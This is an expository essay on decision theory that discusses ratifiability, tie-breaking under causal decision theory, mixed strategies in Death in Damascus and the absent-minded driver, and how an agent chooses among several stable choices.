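Spencer's objection does not undermine the use of ratifiability as a tie-breaker. If an agent can choose an option knowing that it is best, no alternative looks better on the assumption that the agent chooses that option. The option is therefore ratifiable, and a rule that excludes only unratifiable options will not exclude it.

The objection that ratifiability can select a very poor option depends on which theory produced the tie. Under EDT, C is worth 1 and A is worth 90, so they don't tie and ratifiability isn't used to choose between them. The same holds under FDT if the predictor works by modelling the agent's decision procedure.

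Under CDT, the poor option can be among those that tie. Suppose that the agent is already almost certain to take C, with a credence of 94/95, and divides the remaining 1/95 equally between A and B. The causal expected utility of A is then

1/190 × 90 + 1/190 × 100 + 94/95 × 0 = 1.

B and C are also worth 1, so all three options tie. C is the only ratifiable one, so the tie-breaker selects it and the agent receives 1. The agent would have received 90 if it had broken the tie alphabetically, which selects A, or by evidential value.

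This is a real drawback, but it arises in much narrower circumstances than the filter's does. The filter requires C whatever the agent's credences are, whereas the tie-breaker requires it only at one exact level of confidence in C, for a given division between A and B. If the agent were slightly less confident, A and B would rank above C, and if it were slightly more confident, CDT would recommend C without a tie-breaker.

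A far more common problem for the tie-breaker is that no option is ratifiable. Whenever two options tie under CDT and there are no others, either both are ratifiable or neither is, and ratifiability can't settle the choice between the two boxes in the Adversarial Offer. Benchmark theory and tournament theory also leave the boxes tied, so the agent needs some other way to pick. Joyce argues that the agent need not worry about regretting its choice when it would regret any choice.

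That may be good advice for the traveller in Damascus, but it doesn't protect the buyer from the seller. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that CDT lets him break the tie alphabetically, and a seller who expects this will leave box 1 empty. If he realises he is about to choose box 1, he should expect it to be empty, so the boxes are no longer tied and he prefers box 2. If the seller can follow this reasoning, she will leave box 2 empty instead.

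## Why randomise in fixed proportions when the actions are tied?

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer keeps changing his mind because each box looks worse to him once he expects to take it. He could stop this by tossing a coin whose result the seller could not predict. Game theorists recommend randomising in many similar problems, and they usually specify the exact odds. But a player who mixes two actions has to be indifferent between them, so he seems free to take either one or to mix them at any odds.

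### Death in Damascus

The best-known example is the choice between Damascus and Aleppo, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978 from an old tale about a man who meets Death. Suppose the man values survival at 10 and death at 0, the journey subtracts 1, and Death's predictions are perfect.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 9 |
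| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

A follower of EDT stays, because everyone who goes gets −1 and everyone who stays gets 0. A follower of CDT asks where Death is likely to be already. Let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Since the predictions are perfect, p is also his credence that Death is there, so

U(go) = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 9 = 9 − 10p

U(stay) = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p.

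Going to Aleppo and staying in Damascus are equally good only at p = 0.45, where each is worth 4.5. Neither action is ratifiable, because a man who has settled on Aleppo expects −1 and thinks staying would have given him 10, while one who has settled on Damascus expects 0 and thinks going would have given him 9.

### How deliberation produces the tie

Skyrms built a model of deliberation that explains why the man's credence should end up at 0.45. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2012) describes how it works. The agent calculates the causal expected utility of each action from its current credences, then compares each action with the status quo, the average of those utilities weighted by its credences in the actions. It raises its credence in actions that are better than the status quo, lowers its credence in actions that are worse, and repeats the process with its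 new credences. The agent expects to do what it judges best, so finding that an action looks good is evidence that it will take it.

The model allows many rules for the second step. In one of Joyce's examples, the agent multiplies its credence in an action by the action's utility and divides by the status quo. This rule uses a scale whose lowest utility is 0, so here the man must add 1 to every payoff. If he starts with a credence of 0.2 in going, going has a utility of 8 on the new scale, staying has 3, and the status quo is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4. His new credence in going is 0.2 × 8/4 = 0.4. He now also thinks it 40% likely that Death is in Aleppo, which makes going less attractive, and he repeats the process. The table gives the utilities on the original scale.

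| Round | Credence in going | Going | Staying | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 4.56 | 4.44 | 4.49 |
| 4 | 0.449 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.50 |

A man who starts at 0.9 approaches 0.45 from above. At 0.45 he reaches a deliberational equilibrium, because neither action is better than the status quo and further thought gives him no reason to change his credences. Larger jumps can prevent him from settling there. If he became certain of whichever city currently looked better, he would swing between the two forever. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that deliberation in separate steps can oscillate in this way but will settle if the adjustments become small enough over time.

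This tie is unusual because deliberation restores it after any small change in the payoffs. If the journey lowered the man's payoff by 2 instead of 1, staying would be better at a credence of 0.45, as the sweetening test requires. But he would become less confident that he would go, and at a credence of 0.4 the two actions would tie again, with an expected payoff of 4 each.

Deliberation can produce ties under EDT too. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains a result of Skyrms's about Newcomb's problem. Suppose that as the agent grows surer of what it will do, its choice gives it less evidence about what is in the opaque box. An evidential agent that starts undecided leans towards taking one box. As its credence in taking both boxes falls towards zero, the evidential advantage of one-boxing shrinks, until at some small positive credence the two choices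 have the same evidential value. Deliberation stops there, with the agent still uncertain what it will do.

### What the man may do at the tie

Arntzenius, Joyce and Armendt all accept that this kind of deliberation leads to 0.45, but they disagree about what the man should do with the result.

Arntzenius, in *No Regrets* (2008), holds that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision. Since choosing either city would violate this maxim, he lets the man make a "mixed decision". On his tentative view, making one just means having certain credences in one's own actions when deliberation ends. The man is rational if his credence in going is 0.45, and decision theory does not evaluate the journey itself. Arntzenius calls this odd, "to say the least". He distinguishes a mixed decision from tossing a weighted coin, because people rarely have such a device and owning one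 would give the man a different decision problem with infinitely many new options. He also regards the step-by-step model as a crutch, since an ideally rational person would be in equilibrium from the start.

Joyce, by contrast, holds that the theory does evaluate actions and that all of them are permissible at the equilibrium. The man may go, stay or toss a coin with any bias. But he is not permitted to act before reaching the equilibrium if he would lose nothing by thinking longer, because he would be ignoring available evidence, like a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one face down in front of her.

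Joyce argues that a ratifiability requirement would count regret twice, because the utilities at equilibrium already include it. If the man decides to go, staying will look better by 11, and if he decides to stay, going will look better by 9. His credence is 0.45 that he will go and 0.55 that he will stay, so the weighted advantages are 0.45 × 11 = 4.95 and 0.55 × 9 = 4.95, which cancel. Joyce holds this view even when an action is almost perfect evidence that it will turn out badly.

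Armendt drops the requirement to reach equilibrium. On his view, CDT recommends at each moment whatever is best by the agent's current credences. A man who has to leave after the first round in the table should go to Aleppo, and a man who reaches 0.45 may take either city. Armendt points out that thinking takes time and effort, and that finding the exact equilibrium can be very hard when the payoffs are uneven. Anyone who sees that a problem has this circular form can skip the calculation and just pick.

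This heuristic is convenient, but the value of 4.5 can mislead. Death predicts perfectly, so no one who simply picks a city receives 4.5. Those who go to Aleppo get −1 and those who stay get 0. Suppose the man also has a coin that sends him to Aleppo 45% of the time. Death foresees that he will toss it but not how it will land, and so goes to Aleppo with probability 0.45, independently of the toss. People who use the coin survive 49.5% of the time and average 4.5 after travel costs. At the equilibrium, CDT rates going, staying and tossing this coin equally, although people who toss the coin do far better on average.

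Of these options, only the coin is ratifiable. Two options that tie under CDT pass or fail the ratifiability test together, but adding the coin as a third option allows the test to break the tie. Joyce says the coin may be a particularly salient way of picking, but denies that being ratifiable makes it better. He is right if "better" means having higher causal expected utility. But a tie-breaker doesn't have to make an option better, and a follower of CDT who breaks the tie by ratifiability loses no causal expected utility and also does what an evidentialist would advise. This agreement would end if using the coin cost even one cent, because under CDT he should then not use it.

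In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) also tentatively sides with Joyce, arguing that in many of the disputed cases Arntzenius's proposal relies on calculating expected utilities incorrectly.

### When a ratifiable mixture exists

The weighted coin solves the man's problem only under certain assumptions. Halpern made these precise by proving that an agent with finitely many actions always has a ratifiable option, possibly a mixture, if two conditions hold.

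The first condition is that randomising is free. In every state, mixing A and B must give the same chances of the same outcomes as drawing A or B at those odds, with no fee or penalty. The second is that randomising carries no evidence of its own. If a mixture gives A probability α and B probability 1 − α, then for every state K

P(K given the mixture) = α × P(K given A) + (1 − α) × P(K given B).

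The proof resembles the usual proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. For any mixture x, let f(x) be the set of mixtures that would look best to an agent that has just learned it is adopting x. Then x is ratifiable if it belongs to f(x). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists if each set f(x) is nonempty and contains every blend of its members, and if the graph of f is closed, meaning that it includes all its limit points. Halpern's two conditions ensure that f meets these requirements.

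In Death in Damascus, let q be the probability of going. The best reply is to go for certain if q is below 0.45 and to stay for certain if it is above 0.45. A graph of the best reply's probability of going against q stays at 1 until q = 0.45, then drops to 0 and stays there. At exactly 0.45 every mixture is a best reply, so the drop is a solid vertical line, and it crosses the diagonal where the reply equals q. Without the tie, the graph would have a gap at 0.45 and no mixture would be ratifiable.

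Mixing also answers the objection that ratifiability, used as a filter, forces the agent to take C in the three-option case with payoffs of 90, 100 and 1. C, worth 1, was the only ratifiable pure option. But if the predictor cannot foresee the toss, an even mixture of A and B is ratifiable too, because someone who adopts it expects 95 from either A or B and only 1 from C.

Halpern gives an example for each condition. In the first, a very accurate predictor puts $1,000 in a red box if he foresees that you will take the blue one, and in the blue box if he foresees that you will take the red one. Neither box is ratifiable, but an even mixture is. In the second example, the second condition fails because he also puts the money in the red box whenever he foresees any randomising. Learning that you will randomise then makes you prefer red outright, and learning that you will take red makes you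 prefer blue, so no option is ratifiable.

Halpern's other example, from work with Rafael Pass, is rock-paper-scissors with a small charge for randomising. Without the charge, in the only equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time. With the charge, a player who randomises can always do better by playing the best reply to the opponent's most likely move, which wins at least as much on average and avoids the charge. No pair of definite moves is an equilibrium either, so the game has no equilibrium, however small the charge is.

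Harper was willing to dismiss problems with no ratifiable act as pathological. Halpern disagrees, because randomising takes mental effort and it is therefore realistic for a problem to penalise it. He adds that championship players of rock-paper-scissors clearly don't randomise evenly, because they couldn't expect to beat anyone that way. When no ratifiable option exists, he sides with Joyce and advises taking the best action according to CDT and accepting the regret.

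### Problems with no equilibrium

Even when randomising is free, a good enough predictor can defeat it. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, treats indecision as a real state of mind that leads to one action or another by what is, from the agent's point of view, chance. The crucial question is whether Death can foresee how the indecision gets resolved. Skyrms's model values indecision at the weighted average of the actions' expected utilities, which is 4.5 at the equilibrium above. But if Death foresees which city the man will end up in, the man dies either way, and his indecision is worth only 0.45 × (−1) = −0.45. Going and staying both still look worth 4.5, since he has no idea where Death is. He would therefore rather settle on a city, but once he settles on one he prefers the other, so neither a decision nor indecision is stable.

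Halpern's first condition fails here even without a fee. If Death is in Aleppo, a man who randomises always ends up there, so he does not get the corresponding mixture of outcomes.

A reader commenting on Schwarz's post objects that indecision shouldn't count as an option. If it doesn't, the old equilibrium remains, and if it does, the theory both requires and forbids the same state of mind. Schwarz agrees that it isn't a further option, but insists that a theory which recommends indecision must account for what happens to undecided people. In another of his examples, Death has a sister who kills anyone still unsure at the end of deliberation. Arntzenius would exclude predictors who react abruptly to the slightest uncertainty, because he thinks that physical laws are continuous and no physical system could behave that way. Excluding them may save the proof that an equilibrium exists, but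 it doesn't help someone who has good reason to fear being undecided.

Schwarz also considers a Death who always foresees how indecision gets resolved but foresees outright choices only 60% of the time. Choosing either city outright gives the man a 40% chance of surviving, which seems a good reason to do so, but neither city is ratifiable. Schwarz doesn't settle on an answer. The theory might forbid every option, give no verdict, leave the matter indeterminate or add a backup rule.

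If unratifiable choices are acceptable there, they may be acceptable where a ratifiable option exists. Schwarz's *Dionysos in Damascus* adds a third city, Homs, where the man will be tortured. In Aleppo or Damascus he faces only mild unpleasantness if Dionysos foresees his choice, but Dionysos fills both cities with poison gas if he foresees that the man will choose Homs.

| | Aleppo foreseen | Damascus foreseen | Homs foreseen |
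|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Dionysos can foresee a coin toss, so an even mixture of Aleppo and Damascus is worth −1, and each city looks better than the mixture. If he couldn't foresee it, the mixture would be ratifiable and worth −0.5. Mixing therefore helps against a predictor who knows the agent's odds only if the predictor doesn't also know the result. Homs is ratifiable, and Schwarz believes it is the only equilibrium. He thinks a causal theorist could defend going there the way two-boxers defend taking both boxes, but he is equally drawn to letting the man choose one of the milder cities and ignore the regret.

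### Gibbard's puzzle

Even where a mixture is available and ratifiable, the agent may have no reason to stick to it. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls a ratifiable strategy weakly self-ratifying if an agent who adopts it values other strategies just as highly. The 45% coin is an example. A man who adopts it values going, staying and every other coin at 4.5, although none of these alternatives is ratifiable.

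The average payoffs don't single out the 45% coin either. If Death matches the man's odds but can't foresee the toss, a coin that sends him to Aleppo with probability q averages

q × (9 − 10q) + (1 − q) × 10q = 19q − 20q².

The average value is 4.5 at both q = 0.45 and q = 0.5, so a fair coin does as well as q = 0.45. The highest average is 4.5125, at q = 0.475. But a man who adopts a fair coin values staying at 5 and going at 4, so he would rather stay than toss it.

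The 47.5% coin is best if one rates every strategy on the assumption that the other party will have foreseen it. Gibbard rejects this reasoning in games where the players move at the same time. Two drivers who reasoned this way in a game of chicken would both drive straight on, each expecting the other to foresee this and swerve, and they would crash. He thinks the reasoning rests on a confusion between two conditionals. "If I am going to drive straight on, the other driver expects it" may be true if both drivers are rational and know it. But it doesn't follow that if I were to drive straight on, the other driver would have expected it.

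Gibbard's puzzle arises even without an opponent. He imagines that smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, which also makes people reckless about smoking. The higher the probability of smoking a person adopts, the more likely she is to have the gene. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoking is worth 1 without the gene and −9 with it, that abstaining is worth 0, and that someone who smokes with probability q has the gene with probability q. Smoking is then worth 1 − 10q, which ties with abstaining at q = 0.1. Only a person who gives herself a 10% chance of smoking is content with her strategy, and she would be equally content to smoke or to abstain. Gibbard concludes that the puzzle depends on the choice being evidence about something it can't affect.

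He doubts that a perfectly rational solution exists in such cases. Suppose two robots must each choose a foot to jump on. One wins if the feet match, the other wins if they differ, and each can read the other's program. If neither can randomise, they cannot both predict each other in time, because both would then win, which is impossible. So at least one program reasons too weakly to predict the other, even though it can read the other's code. For every such program there could be a stronger one that predicts it, so none is ideal.

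### Probabilities as other people's beliefs

For games between people, Gibbard proposes another interpretation of the mixture. If Dick and Jane play a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, Dick must have the right credences about what Jane will do, but Jane doesn't have to randomise. Dick may simply not know whether he is facing the kind of Jane who does A or the kind who does B. It is then equally rational for Jane to do A for certain, do B for certain or mix them in any proportion. This removes the strange requirement that she use exact odds, though Gibbard admits that he can't work the theory out fully. It also doesn't help with the smoking gene case, because nobody else's beliefs matter there.

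The economist John Harsanyi had shown in 1973 where such credences might come from. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons that only that player knows, such as a passing mood. Each player then nearly always has a single best action, but the other players cannot tell which it is. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria of this kind as the private variations shrink to zero. Economists call this purification, because pure strategies replace the mixed ones.

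In Ann and Ben's game, meeting at the bridge is worth 1 to each and meeting at the square is worth 2. In the mixed equilibrium, both go to the bridge with probability 2/3. Suppose each also gets a small, private, independent bonus for going to the bridge, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1. If Ben goes to the bridge with probability 19/29, the bridge is worth 19/29 to Ann plus her bonus, and the square is worth 2 × 10/29 = 20/29. She should go to the bridge if her bonus is more than 1/29, or about 0.034. This happens with probability 19/29, so Ben is in the same position and the two strategies form an equilibrium. Neither randomises, but each goes to the bridge about 65.5% of the time. As the largest possible bonus shrinks towards zero, this proportion approaches 2/3.

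On this account, Ann follows her own slight preferences, and the fixed proportions describe what Ben can expect of her. The tie only approximates a situation in which she almost always has a reason to choose one action over the other. The account works only if these small influences stay private, so it doesn't cover the case of Death, who foresees where the man will go even when his moods decide it.

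### The absent-minded driver

The proportions matter much more directly when one agent makes the same choice twice and can't tell the occasions apart. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) return to an example of their own. A driver on his way home can take either of two exits or drive past both. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second 4, and driving past both 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

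If he plans to continue with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p² = 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)².

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1.

Now suppose that he follows this plan and arrives at an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so if his credences follow the expected number of visits, he gives the first 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 and the second 0.4. If he takes the exit in front of him, he expects 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues past it and follows his plan at any later exit, he expects 2 from the first exit, since 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and 1 from the second. That gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 as well, so the two actions tie. (The value is 1.6 rather than 4/3 because trips that reach the second exit involve two visits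 and therefore count twice.)

At a single exit, the two actions are equally good. But if the driver breaks the tie by a fixed rule, he applies it at both exits. If he chooses the action that comes first alphabetically, he continues each time, which lowers his average payoff from 4/3 to 1. If his rule is to exit, his average falls to 0. The calculation that gave 1.6 for both actions assumed that he would keep to the plan at the other exit, which is false if he follows a fixed rule. To average 4/3, he has to break the tie at random and in the right proportion. He can do this by breaking ties in favour of his earlier plan, provided that the plan he remembers is to continue with probability 2/3 rather than to take a particular action.

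Piccione and Rubinstein think the case is most troubling when the driver can't randomise. His best plan is then to continue at both exits, for a payoff of 1. But when he arrives at an exit under that plan, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting looks worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. He has learned nothing he didn't expect and his preferences haven't changed, yet he now wants to abandon his plan.

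Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency, although the considerations differ between planning and acting. Piccione and Rubinstein report them as insisting that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. He must take his behaviour at the other exit as given, and he knows he will reason the same way there. On this view, continuing with probability 2/3 is still optimal when he reconsiders at an exit. A companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, repeats that the best plan is also optimal when he acts.

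Suppose instead that the driver thinks his decision now will also govern any later exit. If he has been following the 2/3 plan, a new probability p of continuing is worth

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3. He would therefore abandon the best plan. The only plan that he would not want to change in this way is to continue with probability 4/9 and exit with probability 5/9, and it is worth just 32/27, or about 1.19, beforehand.

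Piccione and Rubinstein argue that the driver might reasonably expect a change of mind now to be repeated later, since the circumstances will be identical, though they don't defend 5/9 as the correct answer. They also argue, rightly, that the standard model of such problems doesn't settle what he controls. But the driver loses money if he counts his influence over the later exit and also uses credences that count each visit separately. To get the payoff of the best plan, he has to combine those credences with control over one exit at a time, or compare whole plans, as UDT1.1 does.

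### Copies, predictions and the best plan

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far the driver's solution extends. His credences of 0.6 and 0.4 come from generalised thirding, which makes an agent's credence that it is in a given situation proportional to the expected number of times it will be there. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved that if the same agent or an exact copy makes every relevant choice, the plan that is best beforehand is ratifiable under CDT with these credences. This is because the causal comparison at a single choice point tracks the slope of the plan's value as the mixture changes, and at the best mixture that slope is zero, so the actions tie.

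Cooper and colleagues extend the idea to predictors by letting an agent suspect that it is part of the prediction. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent, the agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent is the simulation, and loses $1,000 if the agent is real. With a credence of 0.5 in each, one-boxing is better by $499,500 in expectation, so CDT recommends it.

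The same reasoning changes the proportions in Death in Damascus. Suppose that Death makes his prediction by running a single simulation of the man, which tosses its own coin, and that the man has credence 0.5 that he is the simulation. If he is real and goes to Aleppo with probability q, going is better than staying by 9 − 20q. If he is the simulation, his choice determines where Death waits. Choosing Aleppo yields 10 − 11q for the real man and Damascus yields 9q, a difference of 10 − 20q. The average difference is zero at q = 0.475. A coin with this bias has the highest average payoff, but it wasn't ratifiable while the man was certain that he was real.

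Not every predictor runs a simulation, and it is debatable whether an agent should think she might exist inside a prediction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that anything that reliably acts as the agent does might deserve to be treated as a copy of her. They show that if the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly enough with the agent's probabilities, there are reasonable beliefs about being a copy that make the best plan acceptable to CDT. If the predictor's behaviour jumps, as it does when a predictor punishes any randomising at all, in some cases no such beliefs exist. The result also requires random choices at different points to be independent, so it does not apply to Schwarz's Death, who foresees how the coin will land.

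Even where the method works, it guarantees only that the best plan is among those that CDT accepts. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to Dorothea, mutual defection 2, defecting alone 5 and cooperating alone 0. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Three of Dorothea's policies are ratifiable. Cooperating with probability about 0.88 is the best policy and averages about 2.19, never cooperating averages about 2.08, and cooperating with probability about 0.36 averages about 1.68, the lowest of any policy. The slope of Dorothea's average payoff against p is zero at both the highest and lowest points,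 so cooperating and defecting are exactly tied at both.

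## How can an agent choose among several stable choices?

Ratifiability gives Dorothea no reason to avoid the worst of her three stable policies. The same problem arises without twins or mixed strategies. Suppose a perfect predictor puts 10 in box A if it expects the agent to take A, or 4 in box B if it expects the agent to take B.

| | A predicted | B predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | 10 | 0 |
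| Take B | 0 | 4 |

An agent that has settled on A expects 10 and believes that B is empty, while an agent that has settled on B expects 4 and believes that A is empty. Both choices are therefore ratifiable, although everyone who takes A receives more than anyone who takes B.

### Following the starting credence

Let p be the agent's credence that it will take A, which is also its credence that A is full. Then U(A) = 10p and U(B) = 4(1 − p), so A is better if p is above 2/7 (about 0.286), and B is better if p is below it.

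Further deliberation strengthens whichever inclination the agent started with. Under the rule from Joyce's example, a starting credence of 0.30 in taking A rises to 0.315, then 0.345, and eventually approaches 1. A starting credence of 0.25 falls to 0.217, then 0.162, and approaches 0. Deliberation moves the agent away from the tie, unlike in Death in Damascus, where it brings the agent back.

*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) attributes to Joyce the view that the starting credence should decide such cases. One reasonable defence is that someone who is nearly sure she will take B has strong evidence that A is empty, and taking A would not put money in it. But she has this evidence only because she expects to take B, and nothing about the boxes gave her a reason to expect that.

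Tossing a coin makes matters worse. If the predictor knows the coin's odds and fills a box by an independent toss at the same odds, a coin that selects A with probability q averages

10q² + 4(1 − q)².

The coin with q = 2/7 is ratifiable, because A and B tie for an agent that has adopted it. Its average is about 2.86, the lowest of any coin.

### Ranking the stable choices

An agent can instead compare the ratifiable options by what each is worth on the supposition that the agent takes it. A is then worth 10 and B is worth 4, so the agent takes A regardless of its starting credence. Weatherson attributes this answer to Arntzenius and Gustafsson. Harper's filter, by contrast, ranks the ratifiable options by their present causal expected utilities. At p = 0.2 those are 2 for A and 3.2 for B, so an agent using this filter takes B.

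*Back to ratificationism?* calls the first method "look-and-leap", since the agent surveys the stable choices and goes straight to the best one. Agents who leap generally do better than agents who adjust their credences step by step. The essay also raises a doubt about leaping. In Skyrms's model the agent changes its mind in response to evidence, whereas an agent that leaps becomes sure of taking A because being sure of it would be good. A defender can reply that an agent that knows it always leaps to the best stable choice does have evidence that it will take A, but an agent that knows it always takes B has equally good evidence that it will take B.

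A third method is to choose the plan that would have been best before the predictor acted. Planning to take A would have been worth 10 and planning to take B would have been worth 4, so the agent takes A. An updateless agent applies this method to every plan, including unratifiable ones such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If the method is used only to choose between ratifiable options, the agent never prefers a different option once it has decided.

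An example of Weatherson's shows that ranking by value and following the best plan can lead to different choices. The agent can see how a fair coin lands, but the predictor can't. The agent calls "Up" or "Down". The predictor, which foresaw the agent's plan but not the coin's result, guesses how the coin landed. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
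|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, the agent should call Up. After tails, the best call depends on what the predictor foresaw. If it foresaw Up after both heads and tails, hearing Up gives it no information about the coin and it guesses at random, so Up is worth (40 + 28)/2 = 34. Down would surprise it, and it would again guess at random, so Down is worth 22. If it foresaw Down after tails, Up would mislead it into guessing heads and is worth 40, while Down would reveal that the coin landed tails and is worth 44. Both calls are therefore ratifiable after tails.

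An agent that ranks the stable choices by value calls Down, because Down is worth 44 and Up is worth 34. An agent that follows the best plan calls Up, because always calling Up averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127, while calling Up after heads and Down after tails averages 42.

That verdict depends on the 400, which an agent that has seen tails can no longer win. If the prize were x instead, always calling Up would average (108 + x)/4, which is below 42 when x is below 60. The best plan would then include Down after tails, even though the payoffs still available to the agent after tails would be the same. Weatherson uses this to argue against judging decision theories by how much their followers earn. He argues that anyone who thinks a decision should depend only on what can still happen shouldn't appeal to such totals. Defenders of updateless theories reject that premise, so the argument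 doesn't apply to them, as he acknowledges.

As with Spencer's levers, the graded theories disagree with the rest in a final predictor problem. A risky box pays 4 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take it and nothing otherwise, and a safe box always pays 3. Both choices are ratifiable. If the predictor is right, an agent who takes the risky box gets 1 more than the safe box would have paid, and an agent who takes the safe box gets 3 more than the risky box would have paid. Theories that compare these margins, such as Barnett's, therefore require the safe box.

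| | Boxes with 10 and 4 | Risky or safe box | Coin game after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | A if above 2/7 | Risky if above 3/4 | Up if above 1/4 |
| Highest value once taken | A | Risky | Down |
| Best plan | A | Risky | Up |
| Larger lead | A | Safe | Up |
| Permit any ratifiable option | Either | Either | Either |

The risky box example also confirms a worry that *Back to ratificationism?* raises about Skyrms's model. An agent that starts out evenly divided between the boxes values the risky one at 2 and the safe one at 3, so deliberation leads it to the safe box, which is the worse of the two stable choices.

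### Leaving the choice open

The view in the last row of the table needs a defence, since it allows an agent to take 4 when 10 was available. Weatherson attributes this view to Spencer and to the philosopher Melissa Fusco. Spencer's platitude supports it, because an agent that takes B knows that A is empty, and so knows it is taking the better box.

Weatherson gives another argument in *Indecisive Decision Theory*, based on problems like the one with the risky and safe boxes. He claims that no theory can systematically select one of two ratifiable choices without violating basic principles of dynamic coherence, which require an agent's plans to fit with its later choices. He concludes that both choices are permissible and that the correct theory is "indecisive" between them.

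The coin game illustrates the conflict he has in mind. Suppose the agent ranks whole plans before the toss. If the predictor foresaw Up in either case, switching to Down after tails would lower the average from 127 to 121. If it foresaw Down after tails, switching to Up would lower the average from 42 to 40. Both plans are therefore ratifiable, and an agent that picks the one with the higher value will plan to call Up however the coin lands. But if the coin lands tails, the agent will switch to Down under the same rule, even though its plan already allowed for tails.

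Comparing leads avoids this conflict. Before the toss, always calling Up leads by 6 and the other plan leads by 2. After tails, the leads are 12 and 4, so the agent calls Up either way. Weatherson claims that any such rule will face a problem in some case, but the coin game alone isn't enough to establish this.

An indecisive theory doesn't treat the options it permits as tied. Suppose we sweeten B by adding a cent to whatever the agent finds in it. If A and B had been tied, the agent would now have to take B. But both boxes are still ratifiable, so on the permissive view the agent may still take either. CDT does treat the original boxes as tied for an agent whose credence is exactly 2/7, so that agent must take B once the cent is added.

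A little sugar doesn't settle the choice between tea and coffee either, but that is because the drinks are good in different ways, which makes them hard to compare. The boxes contain exact sums, and both remain permissible because choosing either one leads the agent to believe that the other is empty.

A large enough bonus would settle the choice between the drinks. With the boxes, the effect depends on how the bonus is paid. A bonus of more than 10 for taking B, paid regardless of the prediction, makes A unratifiable. But raising the sum that the predictor puts in B from 4 to 1,000 leaves A ratifiable, because an agent that has settled on A still thinks B is empty. The permissive view therefore allows an agent to take 10 when agents who take B all receive 1,000. Weatherson's conclusion is easier to accept when the sums are close.

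### When the best-looking choice hides bad news

Ranking stable choices by value avoids that result, but it has a flaw that the AI researcher Abram Demski noticed while working on a proposal to combine the strengths of EDT and CDT. In his proposal, the agent updates its credences on having chosen an action, as in EDT, and then compares all its actions by what they would cause, as in CDT. The chosen action must still come out best, which Demski later recognised as the ratifiability condition. His first statement of the condition assumed a single best action. He corrected it to require only that the chosen action be among the best, so that the way the agent breaks ties doesn't matter.

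Several actions can meet the condition, and Demski considered choosing the one with the highest expected value. His counterexample to this rule involves people who love smoking but hate that they do. The numbers here are invented. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover and −10 to anyone else, abstaining is worth 0, and being a smoke-lover subtracts a further 1,000 whether or not the person smokes. Smoke-lovers make up 99% of those who smoke and 40% of those who abstain.

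An agent that has chosen to smoke expects

0.99 × (10 − 1,000) + 0.01 × (−10) = −980.2,

and would expect −990 from abstaining. An agent that has chosen to abstain expects −400, and would expect −402 from smoking. Both choices are ratifiable, and the rule selects abstaining, because −400 is better than −980.2.

Almost all of that difference comes from whether the agent is a smoke-lover, which her choice doesn't affect. Abstaining looks better because it leaves her a good chance of not being one. But a smoke-lover who abstains gives up a pleasure worth 10 in order to stay uncertain about her trait. EDT has the same fault in the original smoking lesion case. The agent avoided this fault when testing each action but reintroduced it when choosing between the actions that passed.

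Demski's first remedy was to use CDT for this second choice too. The 1,000 then makes no difference, because it affects both options equally. But CDT needs the agent's credence that it will smoke, c. The agent's credence that it is a smoke-lover is then 0.4 + 0.59c, and smoking is better when this exceeds 1/2, that is, when c is above about 0.17. So the choice again depends on the starting credence. If the agent also accounts for which stable choice it will make, it endorses that choice, whichever it is. Demski concluded that this adds nothing, and that there is apparently no good answer to the selection problem beyond choosing an action from some equilibrium.

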